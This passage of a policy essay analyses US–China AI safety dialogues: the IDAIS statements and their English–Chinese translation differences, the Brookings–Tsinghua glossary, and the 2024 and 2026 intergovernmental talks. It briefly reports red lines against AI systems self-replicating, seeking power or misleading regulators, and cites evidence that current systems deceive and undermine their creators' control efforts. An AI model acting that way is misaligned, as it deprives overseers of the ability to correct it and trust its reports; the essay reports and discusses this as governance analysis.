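| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |
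| Royal Society, London, 17–19 April 2026 | SAIF, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Attacks by non-state actors using AI | Testing before release, access controls, stronger defences | None reported |

Chinese participation depends heavily on where the meeting takes place. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories at Ditchley Park, 4 of them with affiliations in China. FAR.AI's page tags 25 people as signatories for Beijing, 13 of them in China, and 33 for Venice, 12 of them in China. FAR.AI's totals may be slightly high, because the page also tags one organiser as a Ditchley signatory who is not on CHAI's list. A mirror of the IDAIS website has 32 names for Shanghai, about 15 of them in China.

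The Chinese signatories have quite different jobs. In Beijing, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed alongside Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. The Shanghai list on the mirror includes two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps set standards. On the Western side, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, as did several academics with no company ties. Two Singaporean officials signed in Venice, the year before Singapore gathered researchers for its own statement, the Singapore Consensus.

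Some signatories did not attend in person. Fu, Xue and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who sat on a UN advisory body on AI, joined the Venice discussions remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Bengio joined the Shanghai discussions remotely.

### How the agenda changed

At Ditchley Park, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the signatories mostly addressed national regulators. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and to make developers register models above a set level of capability, including open-source copies. They also asked for "red lines", limits that, if crossed, would force a developer to shut a system down at once, but they didn't say what the limits should be.

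They drew the lines in Beijing, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its terms, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
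- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The last line protects the others, because a regulator can't test for a forbidden ability that a system hides.

The lines apply equally to every country, but the enforcement plan would worry a Chinese official more. The signatories wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's regulations met global standards, "as determined by an international audit". They also wanted to prevent the "proliferation" of the most dangerous technologies while ensuring broad access to AI's benefits. An official who already believes that Washington uses safety to keep technology from China would ask who writes the standards, who sends the auditors and who decides what counts as dangerous. The signatories said only that new multilateral institutions should govern.

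IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, covers enforcement in more detail and proposes a scheme with two levels. Models below an early-warning threshold, a level of capability suggesting that a red line may be near, would need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent experts would audit the case, and monitoring would continue after release. Over time, states would develop ways to check each other's claims, possibly including mechanisms built into AI chips.

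A global public good benefits every country whoever pays for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. The phrase was already in the Ditchley statement, according to CHAI's text, but in Venice it became the title. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". This request addresses the Chinese complaint that safety talk comes with export controls, although scientists can only ask governments to separate the two. The suggestion about chips works against that separation, because the United States restricts advanced chips and a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder what else a monitoring mechanism on an American chip might report.

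Chinese leaders use a similar phrase to mean something else. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Premier Li Qiang argued at the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good, and linked this to helping poorer countries build their own capacity. Li wanted AI to be widely available, whereas the scientists in Venice wanted states to share the work of making it safe. The two aims are compatible, but a meeting can adopt the scientists' aim without adopting China's.

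The signatories in Shanghai pointed to evidence that some current AI systems can undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control, and sometimes tend to do so. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed most of the risk in the future. Deception is a relatively easy topic for the two sides to discuss, since Chinese and American companies face the same problem if their models deceive their engineers.

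### Is the London topic harder to read as containment?

The London signatories also addressed the misuse of AI, predicting that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They reasoned that AI lowers the skill needed to do harm and raises the amount of harm one attacker can do. According to their statement, frontier systems can finish in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and can find weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They judged that in two years these systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts in biology to outperforming them on open questions, protocols and laboratory troubleshooting.

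A criminal who shuts down hospitals or power grids threatens Beijing as much as Washington. Neither government gains an advantage over the other when such attacks become easier, and both can work to prevent them without stopping AI development. The statement names the United States and China as having particular responsibility for coordination. Chinese experts had also addressed part of this topic elsewhere. Yao, Zeng and a biosafety researcher from Tianjin University signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a separate appeal about AI and the life sciences.

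The remedies have also become less intrusive on one point. In Beijing, the signatories made market access depend on an international audit, whereas in London they asked "leading AI jurisdictions" to build domestic capacity to evaluate frontier systems. The Chinese text uses *zizhu* (independent or self-directed), a word familiar from Chinese slogans about technological self-reliance. A country that tests its own models doesn't have to admit foreign inspectors, but other countries have less reason to believe the results.

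The treatment of open-weight models is harder for China. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer can't recall those copies, and users can remove the safeguards through further training. The signatories therefore argued that delaying release to allow testing is especially important for these models. They also asked developers to filter dangerous biological information out of the models' training data, but admitted that this would only slow the spread of the knowledge.

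Chinese developers release open-weight models widely and use them to compete with closed American ones, so a rule on open weights would affect them more even if it named no country. The London signatories also wanted companies with closed models to verify users' identities, monitor suspicious use and train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but those companies can do all this while continuing to sell access. A Chinese company that has to delay or withhold its weights gives up its way of reaching users.

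Beijing has accepted some regulation of open models in principle. According to Concordia AI, the Global AI Governance Action Plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference included an "open source compliance system" and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan makes the London demand look less foreign, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese regulators would enforce, because it was issued under the conference's name and had no agency responsible for carrying it out.

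Access controls could be the larger problem. The signatories wanted developers to give "validated defenders" early access to powerful models so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. If the strongest models are American, American companies and officials decide who counts as validated. On 12 June 2026, less than two months after the meeting, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs the future of cyber threats*. The government also ordered that foreign nationals' access be suspended over alleged national security concerns, according to Satter's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*.

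A warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, prompted both accounts. It concerned much the same threat as the London statement, but it came from a group that shares intelligence partly because it distrusts China, so a common threat doesn't guarantee a common response. The London topic counters the complaint that the West has picked a risk that matters only to itself, but does less to counter the complaint that the remedies would bind China more.

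### The English and Chinese texts

Each side reads its own version of an IDAIS statement, and the two versions don't always match. CHAI published both texts of the Ditchley statement, and Tsinghua AIR published both texts for Venice and London.

| Statement | English | Chinese, translated back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | AI "may pose an existential risk" | AI will pose an existential risk |
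| Ditchley Park | AI safety is "a global public good" | AI safety is a common interest of the world |
| Ditchley Park | Developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that systems won't cross red lines | Developers must show this in order to obtain regulators' approval |
| Venice | Many experts expect human-level AI "imminently" | Many expect it sooner than the coming decades |
| London | States should "commit to prevention efforts" | States should commit to joint efforts to prevent these threats |
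| London | Some damage is "now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives are at stake |

The difference over joint efforts has the clearest political meaning. A government could satisfy the English sentence by protecting its own power stations or by working with its allies. The Chinese sentence requires states to act together, which suits a country that objects to exclusive blocs. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English-language report from Yao's institute, uses the phrase "coordinated prevention efforts", which is closer to the Chinese text.

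The English and Chinese versions of the London statement also define non-state actors differently in a footnote. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's orders could therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Officials would soon encounter this difference if they used the statement as the basis for sharing information about attacks.

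Loose translation explains most of the differences between the Chinese and English texts at least as well as negotiation does. Several of the changes also count against a deliberate Chinese strategy, because they make the Chinese text more alarming or more demanding than the English, the opposite of what a cautious censor would want. The mismatched sums of money look like a simple error. None of the texts binds a government, but a Chinese official deciding whether to trust IDAIS will probably read the Chinese version, and Western participants who can't read it don't know exactly what their colleagues have told Beijing.

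### Who organises, pays and drafts?

Chinese and Western sources agree on the four scientists' role. IDAIS says they "convened" the first meeting, and Tsinghua IIIS says they "co-initiated" it. Neither calls them co-chairs, and both treat SAIF as the organiser.

SAIF has Western origins. FAR.AI writes in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it "organized and facilitated" the Ditchley meeting. The press contact was Fynn Heide, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who used a FAR.AI email address. Heide and Conor McGurk later founded SAIF as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, meaning that FAR.AI provided its legal home. SAIF became independent in the second half of 2024, and the two teams remain in close contact, according to another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

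During the Beijing meeting, the Beijing Academy of AI was working with a project that was legally part of an American non-profit. A similar tie caused NeurIPS trouble with American sanctions law, but none of the accounts of IDAIS reports such a problem.

Chinese institutions have been partners only at meetings held in China, while the partners at Ditchley Park, Venice and London were all Western. Chinese reporting on the meetings in China also gave the Chinese partners more prominence than English reporting did. FAR.AI's page says that SAIF hosted the Shanghai meeting "in partnership with" the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Gu's article on the *Global Times*' Chinese website, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025), names all three as hosts and lists Yao's institute first. Chinese coverage doesn't always come from a Chinese author,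 however. Tsinghua AIR, for example, reprinted its report on the Venice meeting from SAIF's WeChat account.

The organisers' only public commitment about funding is that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs. This helps answer the suspicion that Anthropic or another American company is behind the dialogues, but not the suspicion that American foundations are, because the accounts of the meetings don't list the donors or show whether the local partners share the cost. The Venice signatories wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund verification research so that it would be independent. By that standard, IDAIS would be more convincing if it published a list of donors and some of the money came from China.

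It is also unclear who writes the first draft. Tsinghua IIIS reports that the scientists and governance experts in London drafted and signed the statement over three days. The statement contains well over a thousand words of detailed recommendations on two technical fields, so somebody very likely prepared material beforehand. The obvious candidates are SAIF's staff, who include AI policy researchers and take part in the discussions. Heide, McGurk and two of those researchers signed the Venice statement. The best clue to the drafting language is that Tsinghua AIR labels the English text of both the Venice and London statements as the original and the Chinese as the official translation.

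The Chinese conveners may still see the text early. Heide took a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before London, and discussed AI safety with Yao and others. Tsinghua IIIS doesn't say whether the London agenda came up, but the visit gave Yao an opportunity to shape it.

Yao and Zhang can almost certainly block a statement, at least by refusing to sign it. IDAIS has no published rule that gives them a veto, but a consensus statement without its two Chinese founders would lose most of its purpose. Refusing to sign would not let them write a better statement, however, and it would embarrass colleagues they have known for years. Co-convening in the full sense would let them remove an item from the programme before the meeting.

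The statements offer only indirect evidence about how they use this power. The texts from Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice and London contain no mention of export controls, no warning about a Chinese lead in AI and no demand for Chinese access to advanced chips. Each side could be removing what the other finds offensive, but it could equally be that the scientists prefer to talk about AI systems. The London statement no longer includes the requirement for an international audit. Nobody involved has explained why, and the scientists may have judged that governments in 2026 would ignore it.

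The content of the dialogues is a clearer test of whether control of the agenda has moved. Most of the vocabulary, such as "red lines", "safety cases" and "tripwires", comes from the international AI safety community. Equal access to AI, which Chinese officials emphasise in their own proposals, appears only in a few phrases about sharing benefits. But Chinese scientists have also helped develop the safety agenda. Zeng, Guan and colleagues at two institutes in Beijing wrote a paper arguing for red lines against existential risk from AI. Ownership of IDAIS seems to be shared between Chinese and Western scientists who already agree about the danger, and much less with officials who don't.

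### What standing do Yao and Zhang have in Beijing?

Before taking their present posts, Yao and Zhang had long careers in the United States, Yao as a professor and Zhang at Microsoft. This background makes them easy for Western scientists to work with, but it could also lead Chinese officials who worry about American influence to trust them less.

Yao's positions suggest that the authorities trust him with a lot of responsibility. Besides the Shanghai institute, he runs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its new College of AI. According to Concordia AI, he was also present when Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, received the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton on 24 July 2025, during the IDAIS meeting in the city. Chen sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party body of 24 senior officials. Few foreign-trained scientists have such access,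 and an organiser without a partner like Yao would struggle to get it.

Zhang led the technology company Baidu and then founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Whether he counts as a Chinese convener is harder to judge, because his own institute calls him a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title that in Chinese literally means a member of foreign nationality. Someone checking IDAIS's balance by nationality could therefore say that one of its two Chinese conveners isn't formally Chinese. But his institute and his years at Baidu tie his reputation to China's AI industry, and a rule that crippled that industry would damage work he has spent decades on.

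Yao and Zhang also advise Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, where Yao chairs the academic committee. Tsinghua lists these roles on a page that also has a translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a *Science* paper that Yao, Zhang and Xue wrote with Bengio, Hinton and others. The paper warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control.

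The paper shows that their concern is sincere and public. So, by Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, a sceptical official learns little from their signatures on later statements. Fu Ying is closer to the kind of adviser he had in mind. She spent her career representing China's interests abroad, and she signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

This evidence shows that Yao, Zhang and Fu can get a hearing from Chinese security officials, which is the first requirement for a co-convener. It doesn't show that those officials believe what they say about American motives.

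### Has IDAIS influenced Chinese policy?

The strongest claims come from people who run the dialogues. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI reported that Chinese officials, whom it didn't name, "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing. Zhang went further in Venice, saying that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference in forming policies and regulations. FAR.AI quoted him in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) but gave no example. Zhang is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in the project's success.

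Official accounts reveal less. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes Chen's meeting with Hinton and other experts without mentioning IDAIS or deception by AI systems. It reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and spoke of steering it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", and that the guests praised Shanghai's progress. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the same frontier risks in private as in his public speeches, but notes that the official readouts don't specify which risks came up.

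Some later developments seem to echo IDAIS. The closest is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, among other dangers, and 18 large models were tested against them. The Beijing dialogue was about red lines, and early-warning thresholds came up in Venice, where two of the laboratory's researchers signed the statement.

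The dates allow other explanations. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before the Venice one. The framework also resembles safety policies that AI companies elsewhere had adopted. The laboratory co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the meeting's statement. IDAIS may therefore have spread the idea among Chinese researchers, or researchers who already held it may have gone to IDAIS.

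IDAIS seems to have had less success on spending. Its signatories twice asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. One speaker at a forum Concordia AI held at the World AI Conference suggested 10%.

The state's wording is broader. In July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to DW. Emergency preparedness and early warning were both Venice proposals, but they are also ordinary terms in Chinese disaster management. In the same speech, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks". Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "inherent" may mean he worries about flaws in model design, but she doesn't trace the language to IDAIS.

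China supported one of IDAIS's positions from the start of the dialogues. In October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, its Foreign Ministry backed discussions about an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework, according to MIRI. The Venice signatories called for an international body almost a year later.

In 2025 the Chinese government backed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the leadership's immediate priority remained innovation for economic growth. A government with that motive might welcome an IDAIS statement because it gives China a place in those discussions, whether or not its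 officials accept what the scientists say about the danger.

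## What happens when Chinese and American bodies own a dialogue in equal parts?

IDAIS has Chinese and Western conveners, but its secretariat has Western origins. In some other dialogues, a Chinese body and an American body each bring their own team, write their own texts and answer to their own superiors. Two research institutes have worked this way since 2019, and the two governments tried it in 2024 and 2026. Equal ownership gives the Chinese side more control over the agenda than Yao and Zhang may have at IDAIS, but it also lets either side end the talks and gives critics in Washington a reason to distrust the talks.

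### Brookings, Tsinghua and their two glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Each side has its own team of experts. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later signed three IDAIS statements, initially led the Chinese team, and John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American one.

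The teams meet in third countries, and met online during the pandemic, according to Brookings (2025). They held their twelfth round in Munich in February 2025, averaging about one round every six months. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) calls the meeting places "neutral countries". Germany is an American ally, so "neutral" here can't mean much more than neither American nor Chinese.

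The funding is less evenly split than the teams. Up to 2024 it came from Western philanthropists, through the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles, which was also IDAIS's partner in Venice, and Australia's Minderoo Foundation.

The glossary is the best example of how the two sides divide the drafting. Early on, participants found that they had no common definitions of key AI terms, so they couldn't tell precisely what the other side thought about critical questions. Each team wrote its own list of definitions instead of negotiating a single one, and the institutes published the two lists separately.

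Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes the procedure used in Munich. The two sides proposed and exchanged 20 terms related to AI risk, and each then supplied its own definitions of nine. Progress is slow, with ten terms added in about seventeen months. Brookings published the first terms in its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) on 30 August 2024, then added nine on 15 March 2025 and one on 20 January 2026.

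The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), defines weapons before it turns to AI. Its first entry describes a weapon as an instrument for attack or defence that people use to kill enemy forces, destroy facilities or ward off attacks, and then separates weapons from the broader category of "weapons and equipment". The distinction matters because two governments that want to limit AI in weapons need to know whether a targeting program or a radar counts as a weapon.

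Under this method neither team has to accept the other's wording, so neither needs a veto over it. The differences are also explicit. Nobody expects the two glossaries to match, whereas the English and Chinese versions of an IDAIS statement are supposed to match and sometimes don't. Negotiators who have read both glossaries will know that they mean different things by a term, but they will still have to decide which meaning goes into an agreement.

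### What the participants claim for it

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023 and takes part in the dialogue, told China Daily that the "shared glossary" was one of its key outcomes and gave experts from both countries a common framework. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who also took part, said more modestly that by looking at how each side defines key concepts, the teams could map where their perceptions of risk diverge. The point, she said, was "understanding why we define things differently". Her account fits the published work better because there are two lists rather than a single shared one.

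Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* claims a second result for the dialogue, an agreement to emphasise human control over nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders didn't need the two institutes to supply the idea, because the US government had already adopted this position for its own forces in 2022, and a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it in May 2024. The dialogue may have helped Chinese experts satisfy themselves that the proposal wasn't a trap. That would have been useful, but there would be little evidence of it.

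A third result gets less attention and bears more directly on the suspicion of containment. Brookings, an American co-owner of the dialogue, published a Chinese participant's complaint about the American government. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which members of both delegations wrote for the Brookings website, includes Xiao's statement that China sees American restrictions as containment. No such passage appears in the statements from four of the five IDAIS meetings, where everybody signs the same text and anyone can delay it. Because the contributors to the Brookings article wrote separately, Xiao could make the complaint without asking the Americans to agree with it.

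All of this evidence comes from the institutes and the people who attend, who naturally think the meetings are worthwhile. But a Chinese team has kept coming back for more than five years, through a period when Beijing broke off several official talks. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (June 2026) still describes the partnership. If the Chinese participants thought the dialogue was meant to hold China back, they would probably have found a reason to stop.

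### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Although the meeting took place in Switzerland, the two governments jointly called and chaired it, whereas private mediators have called other meetings on AI in Geneva.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated an account of the talks from the WeChat blog of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Yang Tao, who heads the department, chaired for China. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House chaired for the United States.

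The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the officials with most to say about military AI, the subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, were absent. But the Commerce Department writes and administers American export controls, so Chinese officials could object to the controls in front of the people responsible for them.

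Each government described its objections in a summary issued the day after the talks, and PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports both. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. Both called the talks constructive. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes a fuller translation in which China "expressed a stern stance" on the restrictions. Neither summary mentioned the other side's complaint.

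Each side put its own grievance on the agenda and neither could keep the other's off, which is roughly what one would expect from equal ownership. The talks produced little else. Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus" and no agreement or material outcome. Six months later, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu of CISS acknowledged in China-US Focus that some people had become sceptical about the results. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

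### The revival of 2026

Trump and Xi started again at their Beijing summit in May 2026, agreeing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS. The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it together and agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*. The Taiwanese report called this the first AI dialogue, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry had called the Geneva meeting, so the numbering had evidently restarted.

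The dialogue's move to different officials within each government may matter more than its change of name. Diplomats ran the Geneva talks, whereas tariff negotiators run the new ones. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the "competent" Chinese authority, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her ministry no longer seemed to be in charge of the dialogue.

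The two governments have not agreed on a name for the dialogue they jointly own. The White House kept using "super intelligence" after the September summit, while the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke on 28 September of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The different names let each leader present the dialogue at home in his own terms, which is harmless in press releases, but an incident channel needs a precise, shared definition of what it covers. If American officials think it covers only the most powerful models and Chinese officials think it covers AI in general, Chinese officials will expect warnings about other systems that American officials would not think to send.

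Bessent wanted the channel to let each government alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models was involved in a serious incident. As late as 17 November, public statements left open what would count as serious, who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The parallel glossaries are meant to expose this sort of problem, but they deal with national security, and a commercial model that escapes its developer's control would be a different case.

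Bessent set out his plans for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about how far the two countries differ. The agenda he described did not include chips.

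After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included the agreement in a written statement, so for now the only evidence for it is the account of one of the two owners.

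The next round was set for 27 November. According to 聯合新聞網, the two teams had prepared the agenda, participants and topics over several rounds, in person and online. If so, Chinese officials helped write the programme. It is unclear whether the teams met that day. Four days later the Chinese Commerce Ministry issued a long statement on relations with the United States, and *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*, a detailed 聯合新聞網 report on the statement, does not mention an AI meeting.

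### What China gains by raising the complaint

Joint ownership is supposed to address China's suspicion of containment by letting China put that suspicion on the agenda. Some evidence suggests that the form of a proposal affects how Beijing receives it. On 14 September 2026 Guo dismissed an American call to slow AI down, complaining of fearmongering. Two weeks later the same spokesperson described the new dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Both the call and the dialogue concern dangerous AI, but China owned half of the dialogue. However, the call was also a private executive's demand for restraint, while the dialogue came from a summit that Xi had attended and wanted to succeed, so a spokesperson could hardly have disowned it.

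The complaint did not prevent further controls. Within seven months of the Geneva talks, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and the memory they use. In 2026 the new dialogue was part of the trade consultations, the natural place to argue about export controls, but the United States still issued the rule of 16 November. The rule requires licences for shipping certain advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics. On the same day, Mao objected to a different American measure, an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She said that countries shouldn't draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to a China News Service report by 曾 (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

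Xi then met Trump for an hour in Shenzhen. HeadTopics noted that the Chinese account of the meeting has no mention of AI chips. Xi may have raised them in private, or he may have preferred to protect the truce on tariffs. Either way, a government that can put an item on the agenda can also leave it off, and will sometimes do so when it has a lot at stake in the meeting.

On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry publicly returned to the subject, saying the new rule was meant to suppress China's AI development and interfere in its cooperation with other countries. It also complained that the US Treasury, which Bessent heads, had sanctioned a Chinese AI start-up and its investors over claims of trade-secret theft that the ministry called baseless. According to an Associated Press report cited by HeadTopics, Bessent had also been frustrated in November by how slowly the US Commerce Department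 was restricting sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. Bessent, the American chair of the AI dialogue, is therefore among those asking for tighter controls.

He Lifeng can at least complain to someone with the power to do something about it, which no scientist at IDAIS can offer him. But a hearing that leads nowhere can do harm. Take the official from the earlier example, who starts with a 60% belief that American safety proposals serve containment, and suppose that Washington now tightens its controls. The numbers are again invented:

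| What she thinks Washington knew | Chance of tighter controls if it wants containment | Chance if it doesn't | Her belief after the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had not heard China's objections | 0.9 | 0.7 | 66% |
| It had heard them in a joint dialogue | 0.9 | 0.5 | 73% |

If nobody had told Washington about China's objections, a sceptic in Beijing could attribute a new American rule partly to ignorance. After the dialogue, ignorance is a less plausible explanation, so the same rule makes her more suspicious. She would become less suspicious if Washington softened a control after hearing China out, because that would be hard to explain as containment. Equal ownership makes American behaviour between the meetings more informative, and recent behaviour has mostly confirmed what the sceptics in Beijing believed.

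Equal ownership better answers the complaint that the West chose the topics. Chinese officials co-chaired both official dialogues, raised the topics they wanted in Geneva and apparently negotiated the programme for November. But when asked whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, Xinhua reported. A forum owned by two powers leaves out all other countries, including many that China claims to speak for.

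### Either owner can stop the talks

On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the Chinese Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and four kinds of cooperation on crime and migration. Xi and Biden did not agree to restore the military talks until they met at Woodside fifteen months later. In July 2024, after a single round of consultations on arms control and non-proliferation, the ministry put off further ones because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

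In both cases China suspended talks on one subject to protest about another. It chose subjects the Americans were keen to discuss, because suspending talks they didn't value would have put no pressure on them. AI safety could easily become such a subject if American officials grow more worried about Chinese models than Chinese officials are about American ones. Taiwan could still trigger a suspension. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions, according to the Global Times.

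American officials use the same power. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. When American forces shot it down, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and the Chinese side declined. That episode is the most worrying precedent for the incident channel. Officials would need the channel most just after an AI system from one country had damaged something in the other, which is also when one government may refuse to answer to show its anger.

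RSIS drew a similar lesson from the Geneva talks, arguing that the two governments can't fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relations and so need to plan for whatever might derail it. Putting the dialogue inside the trade consultations exposes it to more risk, because a quarrel about tariffs or rare earths could now end the AI talks too. But both governments badly want the trade talks to continue, so the AI dialogue may survive a crisis that would have ended it if it were held separately.

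A suspension doesn't always stop progress on the subject, either. China had frozen arms control talks for four months when Xi and Biden made their statement on nuclear weapons and AI in Lima. Leaders who want an agreement can still reach one after their officials have suspended talks. Talks can also end without a suspension. The Geneva dialogue had no second meeting, and nobody was responsible for arranging one because the two governments hadn't set up a joint secretariat.

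The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted longer, probably because Beijing would gain almost nothing by stopping it. Beijing could tell Tsinghua to withdraw, but the dialogue met quietly, so cancelling a round would have sent no public signal, and it committed neither government to anything. Beijing would have more to gain from stopping the dialogue if it became important enough that Washington would care about losing it.

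### Distrust in Washington

A jointly owned dialogue always has a convener that Beijing trusts and Washington may not. American critics mainly fear that Chinese institutions will learn something useful from the Americans they meet, and that China will use talks to gain time and respectability without changing its behavior.

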